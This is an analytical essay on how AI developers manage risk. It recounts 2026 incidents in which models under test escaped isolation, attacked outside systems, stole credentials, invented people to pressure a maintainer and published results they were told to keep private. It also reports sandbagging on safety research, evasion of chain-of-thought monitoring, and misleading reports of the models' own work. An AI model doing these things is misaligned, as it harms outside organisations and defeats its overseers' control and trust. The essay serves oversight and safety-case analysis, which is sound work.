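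OpenAI had several chances to stop earlier. On 26 May, agents in a training run gained internet access they were not supposed to have, and an internal team observed an instance of this around that time. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to ExploitGym, the hacking test that later led to the attack. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. The run continued until the agents' activity knocked out an internal software service on 4 July, and the next day responders found that agents had taken administrator control of that service. OpenAI made repairs and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, but agents were on the internet again a day later.

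The alert on 27 June worked, but OpenAI had no rule that such an alert must end the test. The decision was left to staff who did not see how serious the alert was. OpenAI says that even by early July, the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the agents' communication with one another.

About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 joined the attack. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, carried out over six days at OpenAI. METR took no payment, though it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the dates under investigation and could remove non-public information,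 but METR says OpenAI removed nothing important beyond what the report notes. The report does not cover OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs. It is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but not of why people let the test continue.

Anthropic's three cases involved three different models. In the most serious, Opus 4.7 took credentials from a real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs of this case, the model eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company whose credentials it then used. A research model compromised a third company's application but stopped once it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic had told all three models that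 they had no internet access, and most of the time they treated what they found as part of the exercise. Two of the three affected organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its account.

AISI stopped all its runs within an hour of the alert. In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 accounted for nine of these, about 21 per cent of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other. The problems began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI publicly disclosed the Hugging Face incident. A second testing organisation reported incidents of its own on the day AISI went public, according to Axios' *Safety testers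 find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

### Blind spot or configuration error

All three organisations ran these tests to make AI safer. One explanation of what went wrong is that people saw the tests as protection and so paid too little attention to their dangers. AISI comes closest to confirming this. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models, and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". Anthropic concedes that an exercise with only fictional targets may look low-risk.

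AISI did assess the risk, but it let the assessment go out of date. OpenAI also had controls that reflected its understanding of the threat at the time. An auditor who asked only whether a risk assessment existed would have been satisfied in both cases.

Configuration errors are a simpler explanation and account for most of what happened at Anthropic. Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, misunderstood each other about internet access, and blocking that access would have prevented all three incidents. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (the match between a model's behaviour and what people intend). But catching such errors is part of the purpose of a hazard analysis. If someone had asked what a model would do without working isolation, the obvious next step would have been to check the connection.

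AISI's case fits this explanation less well. AISI deliberately left internet access on. Some of its instructions wrongly led the agent to believe the task had no permitted solution, but the agent also misbehaved in runs where it had what it needed. At OpenAI, the agents exploited flaws that nobody knew about, which is hard to call a configuration error, and the decisions of 27 June and 7 July were human judgements. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI concluded the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

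OpenAI protected its products better than its tests, which is the best evidence that the tests had less protection than they needed. After the attack, OpenAI ran its product monitoring system on records of the agents' behaviour and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. Testers have to switch off a filter that blocks hacking to measure how well a model can hack, but a monitor that only alerts staff doesn't interfere with that measurement, so OpenAI could have kept one running.

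However, the belief that tests are protective can't explain the trouble OpenAI saw in May or another escape in September, because both arose in training runs, which nobody regards as a safety measure. It seems more likely that developers concentrated on what outsiders might do with a finished model and paid less attention to what a model might do while only their own staff were using it. In a lawsuit filed on 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, instead blames a culture at OpenAI that puts growth and speed before safety, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Commercial pressure could explain why OpenAI resumed testing only two days after finding the compromise, but neither its report nor METR's settles the question, and no court has tested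 Bonta's claim.

### The case for running such tests

AISI says it exists to uncover exactly this behaviour before more capable models are widely used. The argument has force because, before July, deception in pursuit of a task was, in AISI's words, "largely theoretical". OpenAI describes its own case as the first known attack by a group of automated agents without authorisation. Its disclosure also led Anthropic to search its old records, where it found incidents unnoticed since April. Another reason to test models without safeguards is that criminals who steal a model, or find a way around its safeguards, will use it without them.

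It is less clear that the same behaviour would otherwise have appeared in ordinary use. In a test that OpenAI built after the attack, its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more, when they ran with the public product's instructions and software. AISI found no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. But a hundredfold reduction may not be enough. If a model misbehaved in one test run in 100, it would misbehave in one in 10,000 with the product's protections, and 10,000 similar tasks a day would still produce about one case a day.

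The defence justifies looking for the behaviour but not putting strangers at risk, since testers can often observe the same thing without a live connection, as AISI did in its later simulated test of Astra. Simulation is somewhat less realistic, so testers may still need a live connection to answer some questions. They should then have to show that the answer is worth the danger to people who never agreed to take part.

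### What the organisations changed

OpenAI and Anthropic responded first by stopping tests. OpenAI disabled ExploitGym on 20 July and by 25 July had halted all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack. Anthropic suspended its hacking evaluations on 23 July, the first day of its review. AISI introduced finer controls on internet access for its hacking tests and now requires a justification for that access each time. It is also building monitoring that can block an agent during a run.

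OpenAI then announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for the latest models it meant to release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold, as Constellation Research reports. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the new urgency about safeguards to both the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that Astra might reach the company's "Critical" level in cybersecurity. The pause was therefore only partly a response to the failed test. At Anthropic, the incidents led to a temporary halt in training, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports a separate six-week delay to the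 first stage of training new models, which Anthropic says it decided on independently of any security incidents.

These measures did not prevent another escape. On 20 September a research model in training at OpenAI gained limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. California alleges that OpenAI detected the escape within minutes but that the run continued for two more hours, until human reviewers stepped in.

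On 18 November, two days after California sued, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides its safeguards into three stages. During research, models stay in isolated environments. During internal deployment, when staff use a model in their own work, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and monitors it closely. External deployment adds protection against misuse and misbehaviour at scale. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the post, adds that OpenAI no longer thinks it can rely on isolation alone. It has rebuilt its research systems so that the most advanced models train without live internet access and behind several layers of separation. Once staff start using a model, it may reach the wider internet, internal messages and the company's code, so OpenAI depends more on alignment and real-time monitoring. It is also introducing safety cases for training and accepts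 that its measures will slow releases.

OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of a command. That figure excludes the time people take to notice trouble and decide to stop the model, during which a test can also do damage. A faster switch would have made no difference on 27 June, because the staff decided against using it. If California's account of September is right, nearly all of the two hours passed before anyone gave the command. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese report on the same post, describes a more relevant change. The work now stops automatically if OpenAI's monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet during training. This removes the need for a human decision, but it still depends on the monitoring detecting the access.

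Nobody outside these companies can compel most of these measures. OpenAI says its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had to decide without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from a committee of the British parliament, lists enforceable containment, mandatory incident reporting and a power to halt deployment among the gaps in Britain's arrangements. The size of the problem is also in dispute. California says that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times in testing but had made only 27 such cases public. Many of the 80 may have harmed nobody, but a reviewer needs the full list to know how often containment fails.

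### Before a dangerous test starts

A reviewer should first ask what the model could reach if all containment failed. A test that puts written biology questions to a model with no tools needs little more than secure storage for the answers. But if the test involves an agent with its hacking filters turned off, it needs its own hazard analysis, even if the organisation has run it many times before.

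- The analysis should be newer than the model. It should cover at least a failed barrier, agents that communicate with each other, and a task that nobody can complete. At all three organisations some agents went astray when the intended route was closed to them, or seemed to be. The guide words that engineers apply to a pump would have raised this: what does the agent do if there is no solution, or more access than expected?
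- The tester should give a reason for each safeguard that is off. Monitoring that doesn't affect the result should stay on.
- Someone other than the people who built the environment should try to get out of it before the model does. If a contractor runs it, one named person should be responsible for confirming the state of the internet connection. Anthropic and Irregular each had a chance to check and neither did so carefully enough.
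- The tester should write down the events that end a run without discussion, such as any contact with an outside system. It should also name who can stop the test for other reasons, and that person shouldn't be the one who needs the result for a launch. A rehearsal should measure the time from a simulated escape to a complete stop.
- The first batch should be small, with people watching. If Mythos 5 misbehaves in 21 per cent of runs and the runs are independent, ten runs have about a 90 per cent chance of revealing it. A small batch won't catch rare failures. Anthropic found trouble in six of 141,006 runs, about one in 23,500, and only barriers and automatic stops offer much protection at that rate.
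- After a stop, a restart should need a written explanation of what happened and evidence that the repair works, approved by someone with authority over the whole programme. OpenAI restarted on 7 July after repairing the flaws it had found, without having understood how the agents were working together.
- The tester should agree in advance how quickly it will warn anyone affected and when it will go public. It should also keep a log of every escape and near miss. METR wants companies to investigate the most serious cases for root causes, as The Decoder reports, and ideally to have independent researchers do this or at least review the work. The terms should let those researchers examine the decisions people made as well as the behaviour of the model.

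## Deciding on release and internal use

After testing, someone has to decide who may use the model and for what. In established risk management, the maker of a hospital pump, for example, checks whether the residual risk exceeds its limit and adds protection if it does. The maker then repeats the assessment, because a new safeguard can fail or create a new danger. Once the risk is acceptable, the maker records why, and it withdraws the pump if injuries later exceed what it predicted.

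Frontier AI developers follow parts of this procedure: they add safeguards, test again and publish some of their reasons. But Ziosi and colleagues find that they often leave out the safety margin called for in European guidance, which should allow for errors in the tests, later gains in ability and safeguards that stop working. Companies also make the decision themselves. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership may approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Managers at a pump company can also overrule their engineers, but must then satisfy a regulator.

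### Before and after the release gate

An AI model can do harm well before public release, during internal deployment. A company that puts its main check just before release assumes that the danger starts at release, as it mostly does for a pump. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compares harm during internal deployment to a new aeroplane falling on people on the ground during a test flight.

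A check that covered only public releases would not have applied to the models in two incidents, because the public had no access to the versions involved. One was the attack on Hugging Face. In the other, an unreleased OpenAI model ignored instructions to keep its benchmark results private, broke out onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. OpenAI withdrew its staff's access to the model, improved the safeguards and then restored access. It told the public at least ten weeks after the incident.

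Internal use also carries risks. Staff sometimes work with versions that lack the public product's safeguards, and a thief or malicious employee could misuse these versions. Models also write much of the code that developers use to build and test the next models. If a model distorted an experiment without being detected, the error could affect later models and the research meant to make them safe.

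OpenAI's framework sets different rules for internal use depending on the danger. A model that reaches "High" in biology needs safeguards against misuse only before external deployment. One that reaches "High" in cybersecurity also needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal deployment, and at "Critical" the safeguards must be in place during development. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, covers externally deployed models, but internal ones only "in some cases". California requires developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use but, as Transformer points out, sets no minimum standard for how well they do it.

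Developers' published policies provide for more than the single gate that critics describe. An early edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compared three developers, found that they typically planned evaluations during training and after deployment as well as before it. OpenAI now also requires a review before a model moves from research to internal use. It is harder to know what happens in practice. Ziosi and colleagues report that outsiders know far less about decisions on internal use than about releases, and cite researchers who suspect that companies may largely lack rules for internal use. An auditor can compare the date staff first used a model for ordinary work with the date the company finished testing it for dangerous abilities. If staff used it before testing was finished, the auditor should ask who approved the early use and on what evidence.

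A release decision can also go out of date. OpenAI added always-on agents to Astra within four weeks of launch. In November its researchers reported that Astra quietly did worse on coding tasks when they were framed as safety research. It met about 10 per cent of the hidden scoring criteria on those tasks, compared with 16 per cent when the same kind of task was framed as capabilities work. Zvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* reports that OpenAI's monitors had not flagged this as misbehaviour. The record of a release decision should therefore list what would reopen it, such as new tools, longer unsupervised runs, a different group of users or a newly discovered fault.

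### Five risks that each pass

Suppose a developer will accept a 1 per cent annual chance of catastrophe, and applies this limit separately to five dangers. It estimates each at 0.9 per cent, so all five pass. If the dangers are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.991^5, or 4.4 per cent, more than four times the limit. To keep the total below 1 per cent, the developer would have to keep each danger to about 0.2 per cent.

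The assumption of independence matters less here than one might expect. If no two of the dangers could happen in the same year, the chance of at least one would be 4.5 per cent, the maximum possible. If all five always happened together because of a common cause, such as the theft of the model's weights, that chance would fall to 0.9 per cent. A board that looks only at this figure would see the second situation as an improvement, even though any incident would involve all five dangers.

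OpenAI's framework describes how a common cause could arise. If a model could bypass isolation or monitoring, it "could compromise OpenAI's ability to track and mitigate all other risks". Any risk estimate that assumes the monitoring works, such as one for biological risk, would then be too low.

Adding up risks is harder when the harms differ. Older industries sometimes use a weighted sum, or accept an increase in one risk if they have reduced other risks by at least as much. Ziosi and colleagues find that AI developers tend to decide on each risk separately and either omit the total or leave it implicit. Nobody has settled how to weigh a cyberattack against discrimination or a loss of public trust, or whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. A developer can still add up risks of the same kind. For example, it could report one total for all the ways its model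 might contribute to mass deaths, and list the other harms separately.

### How a safety case works

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case starts with a main claim, which its writers break down into smaller claims until they can support each one with evidence. In the argument, they explain why the evidence supports the smaller claims and why these together support the main one.

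Suppose a developer wants to let its staff use an AI agent with access to the company's code. Its main claim is that the agent will cause fewer than 0.005 attacks on outside systems over the next six months, or less than one in 200 such periods. It supports this with three smaller claims:

- The agent will attempt such an attack at most 20 times. The evidence is a record of its behaviour in earlier trials.
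- Isolation will stop 99 per cent of the attempts. The evidence comes from a red team that tried to get out.
- Monitoring will stop 99 per cent of the remaining attempts before they do damage. The evidence comes from planted attacks.

The argument is that 20 attempts times 0.01 times 0.01 gives an expected 0.002 attacks, which is below the limit. This assumes that the monitoring works just as well against an agent that has already escaped. If such an agent can switch off the monitoring, the expected number is 20 times 0.01, or 0.2, which is forty times the limit. The conclusion could therefore be wrong even if all three test results are correct. The advantage of a safety case is that the developer has to write the assumption down, where others can challenge it.

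*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers use safety cases to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. It counts training and fine-tuning as development, so a company could need a safety case long before it plans a release. Ziosi and colleagues describe more ambitious proposals, in which the developer argues that the probability of its system causing a catastrophe will stay below a set limit throughout deployment.

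### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a type of patrol aircraft in service since 1969, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Escaped fuel had probably reached a hot pipe. The design flaws that made this possible were decades old, and the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft only a few years earlier.

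Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the safety case had been the best chance to find those flaws. The people who worked on it wasted that chance because they assumed that an aircraft with such a long flying record was safe, and treated the case as paperwork to confirm this. When BAE Systems handed it over, about 40 per cent of the hazards were still open and about 30 per cent had no classification, yet the Ministry of Defence's project team accepted the work as complete. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them short and easy to understand, and he suggested calling them "risk cases" to remind people what they were looking for.

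Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies accidents, criticized safety cases as a method in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). Her main concern is confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away the rest. She would rather have engineers look for ways the system could be unsafe. Ziosi and colleagues also cite her concern that safety cases are less useful when risks are numerous, ill-defined or hard to model, which is more true of frontier AI than of an old aircraft.

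Defenders of safety cases reply that a good one includes the reasons it might be wrong and the results of testing them. Engineers call these reasons defeaters, and Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby made them central to their method, Assurance 2.0. In the example above, one defeater is that an escaped agent could switch off the monitoring. The developer could test this by starting an agent outside the isolation, on a replica of the company's network, and telling it to switch off the monitoring.

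The reply is correct about what a good case needs, but writing doubts down is not enough. The Nimrod aircraft kept flying even though its safety case listed many unresolved hazards. An unresolved doubt protects people only if it can delay the decision. A reviewer should therefore look for a doubt that the developer failed to rule out, and check what the company did next. If the case contains no such doubt, either the system is unusually well understood or nobody searched thoroughly for problems.

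### Safety cases for AI training

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and says they are difficult to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of ability. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment.

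Most of the OpenAI recommendations that The Indian Express lists are controls, such as cleaning the training data, penalising models that exploit flaws in their tasks, storing records where nobody can alter them, and automatically pausing a run after a serious alert. These are sensible, but controls are only the evidence for a safety case. The case also needs a claim about how much risk remains, a limit to compare that risk with, and an argument that connects the two. Without these, a reader can confirm that OpenAI has a monitor but can't judge whether it is good enough.

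Some of the guidelines do answer Leveson's criticism. OpenAI wants developers to test their isolation by attacking it with models from the same training run, and to measure whether models recognise when they are being tested. If recognition exceeds a set level, the run would have to stop. A model that recognises tests undermines most of the other evidence, so this rule would make developers act on a finding that weakens their safety case.

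On 16 November OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside assessors, whose first work complements its safety cases. Apollo Research will have six people working within OpenAI for four months to assess four claims:

- Training did not give models a reason to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out such subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
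- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

An assessor who didn't write these claims has less reason to protect them, but the terms limit what Apollo can publish. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

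### From "cannot rule out" to release

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity, so it is the best available test of whether a threshold constrains a release. OpenAI announced the first and third steps in the table below in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026). The reason for the fourth step comes from Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The last step comes from Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, which quotes OpenAI's system card.

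| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI concluded | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | It could not rule out that Astra was Critical | Paused internal work with Astra that did not meet new security controls |
| 18 August | Its safeguards had to improve before it scaled up further | Announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models and kept its largest run on hold until 28 August |
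| 1 September | Astra was Critical, and its safeguards were sufficient | Began the release two days later, but kept advanced hacking work to a small group of testers |
| Late September | GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Shelved the release planned for October |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra was Critical in cybersecurity and High in AI self-improvement | Released it |

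OpenAI's 2025 framework required the company to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI halted only part of its work. On a strict reading, it followed the rule, because the rule applied to models rated Critical and OpenAI did not give Astra that rating until 1 September, by which time it considered the safeguards sufficient. It also deserves some credit for acting three weeks earlier, when it was still unsure.

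The timing of the safeguard standard is a bigger problem. In April 2025 OpenAI had defined the dangerous ability but not the safeguards that would make it acceptable. It worked these out in the summer of 2026, while it was developing the model and expecting to release it. A pump maker has to set its limit before it sees the results. OpenAI did this only for the ability, but the judgement about the safeguards decides whether the model is released. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) adds that the company was rewriting the whole framework at the same time.

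*Path to Astra* sets two aims. Malicious users must not be able to use the model for the attacks that define the Critical level, and OpenAI must quickly detect and contain dangerous actions that the model takes without permission. OpenAI doesn't say how often either may fail. It reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5 per cent would still have to get past filters and later detection, so to work out the residual risk, a reader would also need to know how many attacks to expect and how many the other layers stop.

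One of the other layers had become weaker. OpenAI planned to catch unauthorised actions partly by monitoring the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. But InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) points out that the system card reports a substantial decline in how well monitors can do this. OpenAI may have had good reasons to think the combined protection was still strong enough. A safety case would have had to state those reasons, because the decline is an obvious defeater for any claim that relies on this monitoring.

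The threshold had real effects. OpenAI withheld the most dangerous abilities from ordinary users as a direct result of the finding about hacking skill. After 7 August it monitored every use of Astra with tools, and it estimates that this monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing as the work it covers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company also accepted that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt honest users, including people whose work has nothing to do with cybersecurity. A company that wanted only the appearance of safety would probably have chosen less burdensome measures. The delay is weaker evidence of the threshold's effect, because OpenAI also attributes it to the Hugging Face attack, and nobody outside the company can separate the two causes.

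Astra therefore shows that a threshold can change the conditions of a release. To show that a threshold can also prevent a release, OpenAI would have to say what test result would have stopped it from releasing Astra to the public in September.

### The model OpenAI held back

GPT-6.1 Astra is the stronger evidence that OpenAI will hold back a model it had planned to launch. In November the company said it was holding the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. However, the reported reason concerns the model's behaviour, and a capability threshold measures only what a model can do. The threshold may still have played a part, since OpenAI demands better behaviour from a model that can break into well-defended systems. But a company without any framework might also have held back a model that goes beyond its instructions, because customers would not want it.

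The release of GPT-6.2 Astra makes the decision harder to interpret. According to the system card that Zvi quotes, it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, showed more signs of recognising tests, and was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. OpenAI adjusted which risky requests the model refuses after finding that it had become easier to jailbreak. It was also the first model OpenAI released at "High" for AI self-improvement, but that finding could not have stopped the release because the 2025 framework requires only stronger security controls at that level.

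A reviewer should ask OpenAI for the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, the date it was written down, and GPT-6.2 Astra's result on the same tests. If the later model passed the same standard, OpenAI's gate worked. If the standard changed in between, the reviewer needs to know why.

OpenAI's leaders have since proposed moving the decision earlier, from release to training. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, want developers to prove that they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to exceed a defined limit of ability, InfoCom reports. The criteria for the first limit would focus on how well people can monitor the model, an area in which Astra got worse. But OpenAI would base the limits largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step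 reasoning, so a model could become more dangerous without reaching the next limit. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce it.

### When a safeguard pays for wider access

A safeguard can lead people to take more risk, an effect known as risk compensation. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had cancelled out the benefit of compulsory safety equipment by driving less carefully. Later research on seat belts mostly found a smaller effect or none. Risk compensation would also occur if an AI developer cancelled out the benefit of a safeguard by giving a model more users, more tools or more freedom to act alone.

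Suppose a new monitor cuts the chance that an agent causes serious harm from 1 in 100,000 per task to 1 in a million. If the company then gives the agent ten times as many tasks, the expected harm is the same as before. With twenty times as many, it doubles. It could rise further if the company also connects the agent to the internet, where each failure may do more damage. Ten times as much useful work at the same risk may still justify the expansion, as long as the total risk stays within the limit. But the company gives false assurance if it reports that each task is ten times safer and lets people believe that their own risk has fallen by the same factor.

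OpenAI shows signs of such an exchange. After improving the safeguards, the company gave its staff back the model that had posted on GitHub. In *Path to Astra*, it plans to make its safeguards interrupt users less and to expand access to its most advanced abilities. Models that pass OpenAI's stage reviews also gain broader access. Khlaaf and Myers West make the related argument that developers use the language of safety to justify faster adoption, but their evidence concerns military use and the meaning of words.

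These examples show that access grows after safeguards improve, which is also how a careful company would behave. Establishing risk compensation would require evidence that the wider access cancelled some of the safeguards' benefit, and OpenAI's announcements don't estimate this. After the Hugging Face attack, however, OpenAI added monitoring and removed live internet access from models in training, so access shrank as safeguards increased. Risk compensation at AI developers is for now a plausible hypothesis, supported by circumstantial evidence from one company.

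An auditor could test whether wider use of a model offsets the benefit of its safeguards, using records that most developers should already have. For each major safeguard, she would compare how many tasks the model did, which tools it had, how long it ran without supervision and how many people used it in the months before and after the safeguard was added. She would then recalculate the total risk with the new figures. She should also ask what the company had planned before it had the safeguard. If the company widened access only because of the safeguard, she should subtract the added risk from the safeguard's benefit. If it would have widened access anyway, the safeguard made people safer than they would otherwise have been.

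## Changing company frameworks and relying on them in law

A capability threshold constrains a company only if the company declares that a model has reached it. If declaring this would delay the model or require expensive safeguards, the company gains by staying silent. Suppose a declaration would delay a model by a month and cost $100 million in sales. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework. Even if the company were certain to be caught and fined once, it would be $99 million better off staying silent, unless it expected to lose that much from lawsuits or damage to its reputation.

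This incentive can matter even if nobody lies. Tests seldom give a clear answer, and staff who know how burdensome it would be to declare that a model has reached the threshold can resolve each doubt in favor of not declaring it. A regulator could raise the penalty for failing to declare, or let somebody outside the company make the decision. In February 2026 Anthropic instead made a declaration less burdensome.

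### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic completely rewrote its framework in version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. It then amended the policy four times by July, mostly in small ways. The table compares these versions with the one before the rewrite, drawing partly on *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund published by GovAI.

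| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) | Changes up to version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | No training or deployment without safeguards that keep risk acceptable | Promises a delay only in two situations, both of which depend on competitors | Anthropic would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases |
| Competitors | Could lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones | Starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if rivals do or if it has a clear lead | No major change |
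| Reports on risk | Separate reports on abilities and on safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months, covering public models and some internal ones, with reasons why the benefits justify the risks | Must disclose where it has removed text; at least 200 staff see the full report, instead of all staff with regular clearance |
| Outside review | Outside experts gave input | Compulsory only if a model is "highly capable" and Anthropic has removed important information from the public report | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of Anthropic's directors, can also demand a review and must approve the reviewers |

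If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a "highly capable" model, it promises to delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all its leading competitors can already make such an argument, it promises to match them, and to delay if necessary. Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, although Anthropic gives the likelihood of such a race as its main reason for the rewrite. Both promises also require good evidence about competitors, so neither applies when Anthropic is uncertain about them.

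Anthropic still promises the third level of safeguards, which it already had in place. But it now lists security strong enough to stop state-backed theft of a model's weights only among its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot follow alone.

The rewrite also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals. One goal was to build an in-house method that finds at least as many ways around the biological and chemical filters as all the outsiders Anthropic pays to report them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October 2026, ahead of its deadline. Anthropic had written down the standard of success beforehand, which companies have not done for most thresholds. But it also chose the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result.

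### The case for the rewrite

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he argues that the old policy had begun to distort Anthropic's judgement. Staff knew that declaring one of the higher thresholds reached would commit the company to pause or slow down, which he thought would bring the public little benefit. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities and that safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. Karnofsky has a stake in this account because it supports the change he wanted, but it is also unflattering to his employer.

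More broadly, Karnofsky objects that a company may bind itself to the wrong measure. The old policy led Anthropic to concentrate on protecting model weights, especially by limiting how fast data could leave its systems. He considers those limits reasonable, but worries that they took effort away from dull, general security work that would have helped against many kinds of attack. Staff may also follow the wording of a rule they find unreasonable while ignoring its purpose, or turn against safety rules altogether.

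The problem was worse at the higher levels. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect the weights from state-backed attackers in that time without pausing development, possibly for years. Staff could either try measures that were unlikely to work or make gradual improvements and hope that the requirements would not apply soon. They no longer had the urgency that had helped them reach the third level of safeguards.

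Karnofsky credits the old policy with that earlier success. He believes Anthropic made its models harder to jailbreak on chemical and biological weapons than it would have without such a policy. The work required help from many departments with other priorities. Engineers had to build filters into the products and keep them cheap to run, while others dealt with false alarms and customers who wanted exemptions. A public goal gave them all a reason to cooperate. Anthropic also published a report justifying the safeguards, and staff who later wanted to change one had to consider how they would explain the change in the next update. Karnofsky concludes that goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable, which is the idea behind the Roadmap.

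Karnofsky also doubts that pausing alone would persuade anyone. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its third level of safeguards because it could no longer show convincingly that the risk was low. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expects that a company that paused while the evidence was this unclear would look alarmist and that some rivals would see an opportunity. He accepts that a pause could be right one day, but has little confidence that anyone can define the circumstances in advance.

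Karnofsky has a good argument against fixing safeguards years ahead, since nobody knows which will work best. The argument is weaker against fixing the acceptable level of risk in advance, as a pump maker does. Anthropic could have dropped its lists of required controls and still stated how much risk it would accept. His remaining objection is to acting alone, since a careful company that stops may leave the frontier to careless ones. That could be true, but nobody has measured how much Anthropic's presence at the frontier reduces the overall risk, or how much it speeds up the race.

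### Honesty and broken promises

Williams and Freund at first reacted rather negatively to the rewrite, then became more positive. In their view, Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind, kept the promise and used its escape clause, or dropped the promise and explained why. They prefer the last option to a commitment the company would not keep. The first version of the promise already allowed an exception in an "extreme emergency", and the second widened it to cover any rival on track to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

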